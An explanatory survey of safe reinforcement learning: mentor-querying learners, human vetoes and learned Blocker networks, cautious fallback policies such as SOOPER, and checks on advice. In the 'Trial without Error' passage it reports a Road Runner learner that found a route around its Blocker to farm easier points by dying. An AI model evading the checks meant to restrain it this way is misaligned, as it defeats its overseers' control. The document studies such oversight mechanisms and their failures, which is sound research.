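Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero and that, in the limit, the value of the learner's policy is at least that of the mentor's. The learner can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the learner comes to choose the better action more than half the time.

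The comparison with the mentor starts from wherever the learner is, so by itself it would not penalise a learner that had fallen into a trap. A separate theorem, "Probably Respecting Precedent", deals with that danger. It concerns an event *E* that has never happened, such as the flooding of the lab. For every world μ on its list, the learner also considers a copy that behaves exactly like μ until *E* happens and gives no reward afterwards. As long as *E* hasn't happened, no observation can favour μ over its copy. If β is high enough, the learner therefore always keeps the copy of the true world in its set. Any action that causes *E* then has a worst-case value of 0, so the learner does something else or asks. The probability that it ever causes *E* for the first time is at most

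$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where *w*(μ) is the learner's initial belief in the true world and $c_E$ is the belief in its copy as a fraction of that. The designers do not have to describe *E* to the learner or even think of it. The only condition is that a program of limited complexity could detect it.

The drawback is that β may have to be very close to 1. If *w*(μ) is 0.001 and $c_E$ is 0.01, keeping the probability below 1 per cent requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period under the mentor's control beforehand would raise *w*(μ), but it would not raise $c_E$. Nobody can calculate $c_E$ for an unforeseen danger, so the designers cannot know how much pessimism is enough. There is also no bound on how long the learner takes to match the mentor's performance or how many times it queries the mentor before then.

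### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues avoid beliefs about worlds altogether. Their learner estimates no transition model and never observes a reward, so it isn't a model-based learner. It learns only what the mentor does, and it asks when its present state is unlike those it already has an answer for. States are lists of *n* numbers, and there can be infinitely many of them. At each step, it does the following:

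1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The learner looks through its stored states for those in which the mentor chose the same action. If the nearest is more than ε away, it asks, does what the mentor says, and stores the state with the answer.
3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. On a small random share of steps it also asks the mentor, to train the algorithm that makes the proposals.

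The method relies on "local generalization", the assumption that an action the mentor chose in a similar state is nearly as good as the one the mentor would choose now. More precisely, copying the mentor's action from a state at distance *d* reduces the chance of avoiding disaster by at most *L* × *d*, where *L* is a constant that the learner doesn't need to know.

For example, a drone has to decide whether to fly in a given wind. The mentor would fly below 47 km/h and stay on the ground otherwise. To keep things simple, the drone proposes whatever the mentor said at the nearest stored wind speed, and asks the mentor only if that speed differs from the current one by more than a threshold. The table shows ten days with a threshold of 30 km/h and with one of 10 km/h.

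| Wind (km/h) | Mentor's choice | Threshold 30 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | fly | asks | asks |
| 80 | stay | asks | asks |
| 30 | fly | flies | flies |
| 49 | stay | flies (error) | asks |
| 45 | fly | flies | stays (error) |
| 70 | stay | stays | stays |
| 38 | fly | flies | asks |
| 58 | stay | stays | stays |
| 48 | stay | flies (error) | stays |
| 12 | fly | flies | flies |

With the wide threshold, the drone asks twice and makes two errors, while with the narrow one it asks four times and makes one error. The errors with the wide threshold are also worse, because the drone flies in winds of 49 and 48 km/h after copying an answer from a day with a wind of 20 km/h. If each km/h of difference adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a crash, these flights could raise that risk by as much as 2.9 and 2.8 points. With the narrow threshold, a copied answer can add at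 most 1 point, and the only error keeps the drone on the ground on a day when it could have flown.

The drone asks few questions even if it works for years, because each question adds a stored wind speed more than 10 km/h from all the others, and only ten such speeds fit between 0 and 100. But with a fixed threshold, the drone may keep making errors near 47 for as long as it operates, and small risks add up. A drone with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding disaster on each flight has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 flights. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore aim to make the total risk approach zero, not the average risk per step.

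### Why the questions and the losses both become rarer

The learner needs a smaller threshold for a longer run. Plaut and colleagues set ε to $T^{-1/(n+1)}$ for a run of *T* steps, and their learner also asks at random about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ times. For the drone, *n* is 1. Suppose the wind speeds are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *L* is 1, and constants and logarithms can be ignored.

With 100 million steps, the threshold is 1/10,000 and the drone asks about 1 million random questions, on 1 per cent of steps. It asks only tens of thousands more to keep the stored states close enough together. The random questions train the proposals well enough to leave about 100 errors. Each error adds at most 1/10,000 to the chance of irreparable harm, so the total is at most 1/100. Even if the drone gets no reward after such harm, the average loss is at most 1 per cent of what it could have earned.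 With only 10,000 steps, both the share of steps with random questions and the possible loss would be 10 per cent. In longer runs, the total number of questions and the total possible loss are larger, but they grow more slowly than the number of steps.

Plaut and colleagues measure regret by running the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is almost 1 per step, as it should be.

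Both bounds grow in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, which gets worse quickly as the number of dimensions $n$ rises. The drone can cover a line with about ten stored wind speeds, but if it also considers temperature, it needs a hundred or more points to cover a square just as finely. With ten measurements, it could need ten billion points. The table shows what the formula implies when all the constants are 1.

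| Dimensions | Growth of both bounds | Share of steps after 1 million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *T*^(3/4) | 3% | 10^4 |
| 2 | *T*^(5/6) | 10% | 10^6 |
| 5 | *T*^(11/12) | 32% | 10^12 |
| 10 | *T*^(21/22) | 53% | 10^22 |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so in practice a robot that used raw images as its states would never stop asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds grow almost in proportion to time when *n* is large. They suggest starting with recorded data, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole space by answering questions.

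The mentor's policy must also be simple enough to learn. It has to come from a class of policies that the learner knows in advance, and that class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states to which the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, the class "fly below some wind speed" has a VC dimension of 1, because no rule of that form flies at 80 km/h and stays on the ground at 20 km/h. With this measure of simplicity, the next state must also be partly random, so that it can't always be exactly the one where the learner is least certain. A stricter measure of simplicity removes the need for this randomness.

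Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that some limit on how the mentor's choices vary is necessary. Without one, any learner that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. This is because the mentor's choices could differ from one small region to the next without any pattern, so the learner would have to ask about every region.

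### How the three learners compare

| | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | Which world on a finite list it is in | Which world on an infinite list it is in | What the mentor would do |
| States | Finite number | No limit | Infinite number |
| Mentor | Must avoid traps and sometimes choose the best action | Any policy on the learner's list | Any policy in a known, learnable class |
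| Compared with | The best policy | The mentor, from the learner's position | The mentor, from the same start |
| Questions | Bounded, with high probability | Probability falls to zero at an unknown rate | Bounded, but badly in many dimensions |
| Computation | Feasible for short lists | Not feasible in general | No beliefs to compute, but still expensive |

Suppose that in the grid with the key and the door, the mentor usually takes the 20-move route over the nails, worth 954, and occasionally the detour, worth 971. Kosoy's learner would eventually settle on the detour if its horizon were long enough. The learner of Plaut and colleagues never observes a reward, so it cannot find out that the detour is better. Cohen and Hutter's learner can do better than its mentor, but it is only guaranteed to match it.

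### Mentors who are unsafe or miss the danger

Real mentors make fatal mistakes, and none of the three guarantees protects against them. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor, and the theorem about precedent does not cover events that the mentor causes. Kosoy requires a mentor who never enters a trap. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) conceded that this is unrealistic for humans. The requirement also makes the method unsuitable for the problem Kosoy ultimately cared about, using AI to prevent catastrophes that people could not prevent by themselves.

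Kosoy responded by weakening the requirement. The 2017 version allows "corrupt" states, in which the mentor and the reward signal both stop being reliable, for example because someone has tampered with them. The mentor only has to behave well outside these states, and under further assumptions the learner stays out of them. Kosoy was working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New paper* (2019) also mentions a variant in which the learner can deal with catastrophes that the mentor could not have handled alone.

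Another objection is that the mentor may not recognise a danger. This is a serious weakness of methods in which a person watches the learner and intervenes, or judges its behaviour on video, as Rahtz and colleagues' contractors did. Cohen and Hutter reply that their mentor doesn't have to recognise dangers. A person who couldn't say which long sequences of commands would wreck a power station is still very unlikely to enter one by accident, and a sufficiently pessimistic learner probably won't enter one before the mentor does.

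This reply works best while the learner stays in situations the mentor is used to. Suppose the learner has brought a chemical plant into a state no operator has seen, and then asks for help. The operator has to choose something, and may know no better than the learner which valve is safe. The theorems deal with this by assuming that the mentor's policy is defined, and in Kosoy's case safe, in every state the learner can reach.

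A different version of the objection applies to Plaut and colleagues, because the state may not show a danger. If the drone measures only the wind, a calm day with ice on the rotors looks like any other calm day, and the drone flies without asking. They discuss a similar case in which the risk from a spot on an X-ray rises sharply at a size of 3 mm, so a suitable description of the state would have to place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The learner must be able to measure the distance to the nearest stored state under that description, though it doesn't need the description itself. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

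### Too much to compute

Cohen and Hutter accept that a computer could run their learner only with a very simple set of worlds. They present the learner as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, and expect it to benefit from any progress in approximate Bayesian reasoning. Whether an approximation would still respect precedent is an open question. The proof depends on always keeping one particular unlikely world in the set, and an approximation that saves time by dropping unlikely worlds might drop that one.

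A finite list doesn't remove the difficulty either. In Mentee's test grid, each of the 100 squares could be empty or contain a wall, a dispenser or a trap, which makes 4^100 possible grids, or about 10^60. Kosoy's learner would have to go through all of them before each action. Mentee could handle this number because the contents of each square were independent of the others, so it stored separate probabilities for each square. Few real environments can be split into independent parts like this. Mentee also planned only six steps ahead, by sampling possible futures.

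Plaut and colleagues' learner avoids these calculations, but it needs a list of policies that approximates the mentor's whole class, and building that list also takes a lot of computation. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### When to ask in practice

The rules that people can run today are much cruder. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh, Plaut et al., 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask in 19 simulated environments, including grid worlds, video games and a robot arm. A "novice" that had mastered its training tasks faced unfamiliar ones with an expert available. At each step, the method gave control to the novice or the expert based on the current state and the novice's internal signals, without planning in a world model. The method could not practise with the expert beforehand.

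The score is the reward minus a penalty for every step the expert takes. The penalty is a fraction of the expert's usual reward per step, which is 0.2 if the expert usually earns 10 in 50 steps. With a fraction of one half, each expert step subtracts 0.1, so leaving all 50 steps to the expert scores 10 − 5 = 5, less than the 6 a novice might earn by itself. The novice could score higher still by asking for help on a few well-chosen steps. Danesh and colleagues varied the fraction between 0 and 1 and combined the results.

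No method was consistently the best. To estimate what was possible, Danesh and colleagues trained another policy directly on the test tasks with the expert present, and all the methods fell well short of the best policies. They attributed this to the simple kinds of rules the methods can express, rather than to how they chose a rule before the test. They had chosen rules by simulating the test with a deliberately weakened novice playing the novice and the real novice playing the expert.

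In these experiments, the penalty for a question is fixed, and the penalty for a mistake is the reward the novice misses. A method can therefore score well by asking fewer questions and accepting an occasional disaster, but a learner facing Heaven or Hell must not make that tradeoff.

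## Limiting risk with vetoes and a cautious fallback policy

A learner that decides when to ask for help may not notice that it needs help. The alternative is to let it act freely and stop it just before it does something dangerous. A person can watch every action and veto the bad ones, or a program can hand control to a cautious policy when the risk gets too high. The learner can't overrule a veto or a handover, so both are constraints rather than advice.

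### Blocking moves into lava

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) puts a program between the learner and its environment. On a grid with lava pits, a person checks each move the learner proposes. If the move leads into lava, the program blocks it. The learner stays on its square and receives a reward of −200 or less, with no sign that anyone intervened. The program stores the blocked state-action pair and blocks it automatically from then on, so the person can leave after the learner has tried every catastrophic action once. The method works for any learner, with or without a model.

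On a large map, the person may have to keep supervising for a long time. In one room of Toro Icarte and colleagues' random maps, a thorough learner would need more than 200 vetoes to keep it out of the holes. If the program stores each veto with the whole state, the learner would need as many again for every new combination of keys and cookies. Storing only the square and the move would avoid the repeats, but someone has to know that cookies don't affect holes.

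An adviser with rough value estimates can rule out actions without watching the agent. Suppose every estimate is within β of the true value, and the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest one in that state. If β = 5 and the best action is worth 971, its estimate is at least 966 and no other estimate can exceed 976. The gap is at most 10, or 2β, so the program never blocks the best action. It can still allow an action worth as little as 951, if that action's estimate is 956 and the best action's is 966.

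Every permitted action is therefore at most 4β worse than the best one. Abel and colleagues state this as a limit on the loss of the learner's whole policy, but their proof covers only a single action. A learner that loses 4β at every step can lose up to 4β/(1 − γ) in total, or 400β when γ = 0.99.

In the experiments, a program stood in for the person. In a simplified version of Pong, moving the paddle too fast counted as a catastrophe. Over 400,000 actions, a learner without vetoes had a total return about five times worse than one with them, mainly because it kept incurring the penalty for speeding. In another task, the program stopped a taxi from dropping its passenger anywhere except the destination. This helped Q-learning, and helped R-MAX much more, because R-MAX would otherwise have explored what happens after leaving the passenger on each of the other squares.

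### Four and a half hours of watching

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people oversee model-free learners playing three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

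In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. With oversight, the learners played well and caused no catastrophes in either game, compared with more than 10,000 in each without it. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, oversight reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

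Saunders and colleagues also tried punishing catastrophes without blocking them. The learners never stopped causing them, even when the penalty was larger than any reward they could get. In Pong, this happened because the learner forgot what it had learned. A learner that avoids the bottom of the screen gets no new examples of what happens there, and further training gradually overwrites the old ones' effect. The probability that it would choose a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The learner stopped attempting catastrophes when Saunders and colleagues stopped training it and made it always choose its most probable action. The Blocker therefore has to stay on as long as the learner keeps training.

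In Road Runner, a learner found a way around its Blocker. A player who dies at the right moment goes back to repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained few similar situations. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

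The human time required is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. If a learner was already careful and attempted a catastrophe only once in 100,000 observations, it would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year in Montezuma's Revenge, where the learner takes a long time to reach all the ledges it could fall from.

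They also chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Abel and colleagues point out that a fast car needs more warning, because once an obstacle is close it is too late to brake.

### A veto combined with a learned model

A learner that needs less experience should also need less human supervision. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) tests this on two small grids, one with fire and one with water around an island. The learner moves at random for 50 episodes and trains a model on the results. For the next 150 episodes, it plans by simulating random action sequences with the model and taking the first step of the best one. A model-free learner then starts from the successful runs and trains for another 1,000 episodes. A person blocks dangerous moves for the first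 25 episodes, or up to 1,000 steps, and a Blocker does so afterwards.

| Catastrophes during training | Fire grid | Island |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, no veto | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free, with veto | 54 | 157 |
| With model, no veto | 49 | 100 |
| With model and veto | 7 | 22 |

The model and the veto worked much better together than either did alone, partly because the Blocker learned from better examples. After 1,000 steps of human oversight on the island, it matched the person's decisions on 89 per cent of test cases, compared with 78 per cent for a Blocker trained on a model-free learner. But according to the published schedule, the person oversees the learner only while it moves at random. If so, the better examples would come from random moves, which a model-free learner could also make.

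Averaged over four amounts of training data, Prakash and colleagues' Blocker caught slightly fewer of the dangerous actions than the alternative (98 per cent against 98.5), although they say it caught more. Its advantage was that it blocked fewer safe actions. With 1,000 steps of data, it caught every dangerous action in the test set, yet the learner still ended up in the water 22 times. The learner probably reached situations later that the test set didn't cover, which is also how the Road Runner Blocker failed.

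*UniIntervene++* (2026) reports that robots that learn with human takeovers still generally depend on an operator to watch, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. Its system trains a second program to do all three while the robot learns, and keeps the person as a last resort.

### Replacing the person with a backup policy

A cautious backup policy can also take over when the learner proposes an action that is too risky. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) compare the learner's proposed action with the one the backup policy would take. If the learner's action raises the chance of failure by more than a set threshold, the backup policy takes control, and for the learner the episode ends with a reward of −1. Their method, SAILR, works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and they tested it with a model-free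 one.

The final policy can do worse than the best one by up to 2*P*/(1 − γ), plus a training error, where *P* is the probability that the backup policy would interrupt the best policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. Leaving aside the training error, the loss is then at most 2 when *P* is 1 per cent, but when *P* is 50 per cent the limit is 100, the largest loss possible. The guarantee is therefore useful only if interruptions of the best policy become rare, and Wagener and colleagues don't prove that they do.

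Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* for a model-based method called SOOPER. Its fallback interrupts good behaviour less often as the model improves. The fallback is a prior policy, available before learning starts, and is usually cautious rather than good at the task. In the main test, it drives a model race car slowly round some tyres to a goal.

### The cost budget and the switching rule

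SOOPER keeps rewards and costs separate. The car earns a reward for approaching the goal and incurs a cost for hitting a tyre or leaving the track. The expected total cost of each episode, discounted like the reward, must not exceed a budget *d* set by the designers. Arriving sooner therefore can't make up for a crash.

Before each action, SOOPER estimates what it would cost to take that action and then let the prior policy finish the episode. The estimate comes from a set of neural networks that the learner trains on its experience:

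$$Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\bigl(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\lVert\sigma(s_k,a_k)\rVert\bigr)\right]$$

where the imagined run starts with action *a* in state *s*, *c* is the cost of each step and σ measures how far the networks disagree about the next state. The term with λ makes the estimate pessimistic, because wherever the model is unsure, it adds an extra cost. Calculating the true worst case over all plausible models would be intractable. Wendl and colleagues prove that with a large enough λ this simpler sum is at least as high.

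If the learner has already spent *C* by step *t*, it may take the action only if

$$C+\gamma^t Q_c(s,a)<d$$

If the cost so far plus an action's discounted pessimistic future cost exceeds the budget, the prior policy takes over until the episode ends. Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has incurred a cost of 6. An action with a discounted pessimistic future cost of 3 brings the total to 9, so the learner may take it. An action with a future cost of 4.5 would bring the total to 10.5 and trigger the fallback.

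If an action fails the check, the learner can still fall back to the prior policy without exceeding the budget, because the previous action passed the same check. When the learner takes the action that brings the total to 9, that total already includes what the prior policy would add by finishing from there.

The rule becomes less strict as the learner gathers data. In the example, the total of 4.5 might consist of a predicted cost of 2 and a penalty of 2.5 for disagreement. If experience in similar situations lowers the penalty to 1, the total falls to 3 and the rule allows the action.

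The budget limits the average cost, so it doesn't rule out accidents. A crash with a cost of 500 in one episode out of 100 adds only 5 to the average, half the budget of 10. Discounting also makes late accidents count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts for about 5 per cent of its cost. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work a version that keeps the learner out of particular states with high probability. That would be closer to what a learner facing traps needs.

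### Ending imagined runs where the fallback would take over

The learner trains its policy inside the model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the switching rule would switch to the prior policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from that point on.

Suppose the learner has earned 30 when the rule would intervene, and the prior policy would earn at least 40 more. Without discounting, the run counts as 70. The learner learns to choose a run that stays within the rule if it earns 90, but letting the prior policy take over is better if the best such run earns only 60. SAILR ends runs at the same point but gives a fixed reward of −1, regardless of how much its backup policy would have earned.

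Ending runs this way means the policy search doesn't have to handle the cost limit separately. Any standard learning algorithm can maximise the reward, because the imagined world already accounts for the fallback.

The learner also receives a bonus wherever the networks disagree. Their disagreement thus makes it optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. The best route may fail the check at first only because the model is unsure about it. Without the bonus, the learner might settle for a worse route and never collect the data needed for the better one to pass. Earlier methods dealt with this by first exploring without regard to reward, so they could perform very poorly until that stage ended.

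Wendl and colleagues tested the learner in simulation without the early endings. It then had no incentive to avoid the fallback policy, and its costs remained high in two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving the race car. With the early endings, it used the fallback policy less and less often.

### What the theorems promise

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that:

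- random disturbances follow a normal distribution
- the effects of actions, the rewards and the costs change smoothly, within known limits
- the true effects of actions always lie within the model's error bars
- the prior policy is safe.

The second theorem bounds regret relative to the best policy that stays within the budget. Over *N* episodes, total regret grows at most in proportion to Γ^(7/2)√*N*, where Γ measures how much can be learned about the dynamics from *N* episodes. If Γ were constant, running 100 times as many episodes would reduce the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth. But Γ grows with *N*, so the theorem guarantees that average regret approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of *N*, as it does for very smooth dynamics.

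The constants in the bound can be enormous. The proof requires a prior policy random enough to occasionally take any action the best policy might take. For steering between −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, one factor in the bound is *e*^200, or more than 10^86. The theoretical exploration bonus contains the same factor, so in practice people have to set the bonus by hand.

### What makes a prior policy safe

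The strongest assumption, that the prior policy is already safe, has two parts. First, from the usual starting states, the prior policy must stay within the budget in every world that is plausible under the initial model. Second, from every state, its true future cost must be no higher than the best policy's. The safety proof needs only the first part. If the second fails, Wendl and colleagues expect the learner to settle on the best policy it can reach while keeping the fallback within the budget, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

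If the prior policy itself exceeds the budget, the learner has nothing safe to fall back on. Suppose the budget is 10 but the prior policy's true cost is 12. With a correct estimate, the rule would reject the learner's first action, and the prior policy would then exceed the budget by itself. If the estimate is always 4 too low, the prior policy's cost appears to be 8, and the rule lets the learner add most of the remaining 2, so the true total can approach 14.

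Kosoy's theory similarly requires a mentor that never enters a trap. But engineers can make a prior policy before the learner enters the real world, for example in a simulator. They usually vary friction, weight and other properties during training (domain randomisation). *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this isn't enough. If a policy receives safety penalties of 4, 6 and 17 in three versions of the simulator, its average is 9 and it passes a limit of 10, but the real robot may resemble the third version. SPiDR therefore adds a penalty wherever the versions disagree about what happens next, so the policy avoids those situations.

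As and colleagues prove that the policy will be safe in reality if this extra cost is large enough to cover the difference between simulator and reality. Measuring that difference requires real data, so they use disagreement between the simulators instead. An error that all the simulators share, such as leaving out a delay in the steering, produces no disagreement.

A prior policy can also come from recorded data. The learner fits a model to the data and trains a policy in that model, with penalties for going where there is little data.

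The simplest sign of an unsafe prior policy is that its average cost exceeds the budget when it acts alone. Testing it only from the usual starting point isn't enough, because the learner may hand over the car at a speed the prior policy would never have reached. A second useful test is to compare the cost after each takeover with the estimate SOOPER made beforehand. If the real cost is higher on average, or the car often ends up outside the model's error bars, the guarantee no longer applies.

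Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. After 128 runs without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If an accident is irreversible, the first clear evidence against the prior policy may come too late.

### Simulated robots and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, which included walking robots and the race car. They trained each prior policy with SPiDR under altered physics. For the race car, the training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods, CRPO and Primal-Dual, which are meant to meet the cost limit by the end of training but can exceed it during training. All methods started from the same prior policy and ran with five random seeds.

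SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five tasks. Its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues checked the limit against an average over 128 runs, so single runs may have exceeded it.

SOOPER also worked with images. It had to swing up a pole on a cart without entering a forbidden part of the track, using three consecutive 64×64 greyscale images as input. It stayed within its cost limit and came close to the best possible reward. In another test, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator, and SOOPER again beat the other methods while staying within the limit.

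The real race car is remote-controlled and receives 60 commands a second, with delays in both its steering and its position measurements. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added little. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout learning. In a second version, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of real driving data, and SOOPER again improved on it while staying within the limit.

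In further simulations, the prior policy helped guide learning. When Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, learners that started from scratch didn't master the task within 200 episodes, even with a safe fallback. Another learner started from a policy trained on the larger goal and used simple braking as its fallback. It stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

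SOOPER reached about the same final performance with each of three prior policies that differed in how cautious they were. All three were safe to begin with, so the test doesn't show what happens when the central assumption, that the prior policy is safe, is false. Costs also stayed within the limit under random disturbances of up to an eighth of each control's full range, although the prior policies had trained without them.

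The results still depend on the settings. A larger λ kept costs within the limit more reliably but lowered performance. The learner stuck to familiar routes when the exploration bonus was too small and wasted episodes when it was too large. In a follow-up from the same group, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise methods of this kind for being too cautious and for using bonuses that need careful tuning.

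Their alternative samples several plausible models from what the learner knows and requires the policy to stay within the budget in every one. A policy with costs of 4, 6 and 17 in three such models would fail, whatever its average. They also replace the bonus with a minimum amount of information that each episode must gather, so the learner explores only when its best current policy would gather less than that. Their method still needs at least one policy that is safe from the start, and they note that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of the dynamics.

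## Checking advice and measuring its effect

An unsafe prior policy or a mistaken hint does the least damage if someone catches it before the learner acts on it. Some faults are visible in the advice itself, but others appear only when the learner follows the advice or after the advice stops.

### Before learning starts

A program can test a temporal formula for contradictions without a map. For example, "never step on nail1" and "eventually step on nail1" cannot both hold, so an automaton built from both has no path to an accepting state.

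More often, advice is contradictory only on a particular map. For example, the learner can't both get the key and avoid all nails if a row of nails cuts off the key. To detect this, the program searches from the start over pairs of a square and an automaton state. With 100 squares and three automaton states, there are at most 300 pairs. The search should treat unexplored squares as open floor. Then, if it finds no route that satisfies the advice, none exists, but a route it does find may run into a wall.

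The program should also search for a route that breaks the advice. If there is none, the advice has no effect. This check would catch the mistranslation of "stay off the nails" as ◇¬at(nail), which holds as soon as the learner stands on bare floor.

Testing advice in a rough model shows whether it produces the behavior the adviser intended. For example, a learner told only to avoid nails can comply by walking back and forth between two empty squares. An adviser who sees this will add an instruction to get the key.

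In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write programs that recommend moves in key-and-door tasks. They ran each program and, if it failed, described the failure in plain language and asked for a new version. The simplest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six. Some faulty programs led the agent in circles or alternated between the same few actions.

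*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a seemingly harmless rule, "whenever you are on a ladder, go up", made learning much worse in a simple game without threats. But in a block-stacking task, the learner improved when it queried an expert in situations where its choice of action was uncertain.

Trial runs take time, so *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) uses them only when the language model's proposed actions are too inconsistent with each other. The system then tries one of the actions in a simulated copy of the network and reports the result to the model. A stricter consistency threshold lowers the risk of error but requires more trials. The consistency check misses mistakes that the model makes every time.

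### While the learner follows the advice

Some advice contains a prediction that the learner can test. Suppose a planner predicts that a route will work nine times in ten, and the learner fails on five of its first ten attempts. If the prediction were correct, five or more failures would occur in only about one in 600 sets of ten attempts, so the learner should stop relying on it.

Advice such as "get the key first" does not include a reward prediction, but the learner can still measure its effect by ignoring it in a random half of episodes and comparing the rewards in the two halves. Comparing early episodes with late ones would mix the effect of the advice with the learner's improvement from practice. The random comparison measures only the immediate effect of the advice, because both halves train the same model. What the model learns from episodes with advice also affects episodes without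 it.

A person can check a language model's advice against what happened. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration for Real-Time Optimal Power Flow* (2026) describes a learner that controls an electricity grid and receives a reward based partly on a language model's scores. An expert reviews scores that look questionable alongside recent actions and outcomes, and corrects them before the learner trains on them.

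*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes an automatic check on each recommended action. A model-free learner keeps a low and a high estimate of every action's value. It accepts the advice only if the recommended action's low estimate is within a set tolerance of the highest of the high estimates. With a tolerance of 0.2, a recommended action with a low estimate of 0.6 passes only if no action's high estimate exceeds 0.8.

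The check accepted about 47 per cent of deliberately corrupted advice and 65 per cent of correct advice. It rejected so much correct advice that the learner earned slightly more reward without it, even when half the advice was corrupted. The check is strictest about actions the learner has hardly tried, whose low and high estimates are far apart, but exploration advice is most useful for those actions.

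### How far to trust an adviser

Instead of accepting or rejecting advice outright, a learner can weight it by how often the adviser is right. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, worked this out for a model-free learner whose adviser marks some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Let *C* be the probability that a mark is correct, and Δ the number of "right" marks for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

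$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With *C* = 0.8 and two more approvals than disapprovals, this is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. Equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals give 0.5.

The learner multiplies this probability by its own estimate, so the advice has less influence as the learner gathers evidence against it. Suppose there are two actions, and the learner's own experience gives the approved one only a 10 per cent chance of being better. The products are 0.1 × 0.94 for the approved action and 0.9 × 0.06 for the other. After rescaling them to sum to 1, the learner takes the approved action with probability 0.64. If more experience lowers its own estimate to 1 per cent, that probability drops to 0.14.

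If the learner overestimates the adviser's reliability, it takes much longer to recover from bad advice. Suppose the true reliability is 0.6 but the learner assumes 0.95. Two net approvals of an action then give a probability of 0.997 that it is the best action, instead of 0.69. To overrule them, the learner needs evidence that outweighs odds of 361 to 1 instead of 2.25 to 1. If the learner assumes a reliability of 1, a single wrong mark can set the probability of the best action to zero. The advice then acts as a constraint that experience can never lift, because the learner multiplies its own estimate for that action by zero.

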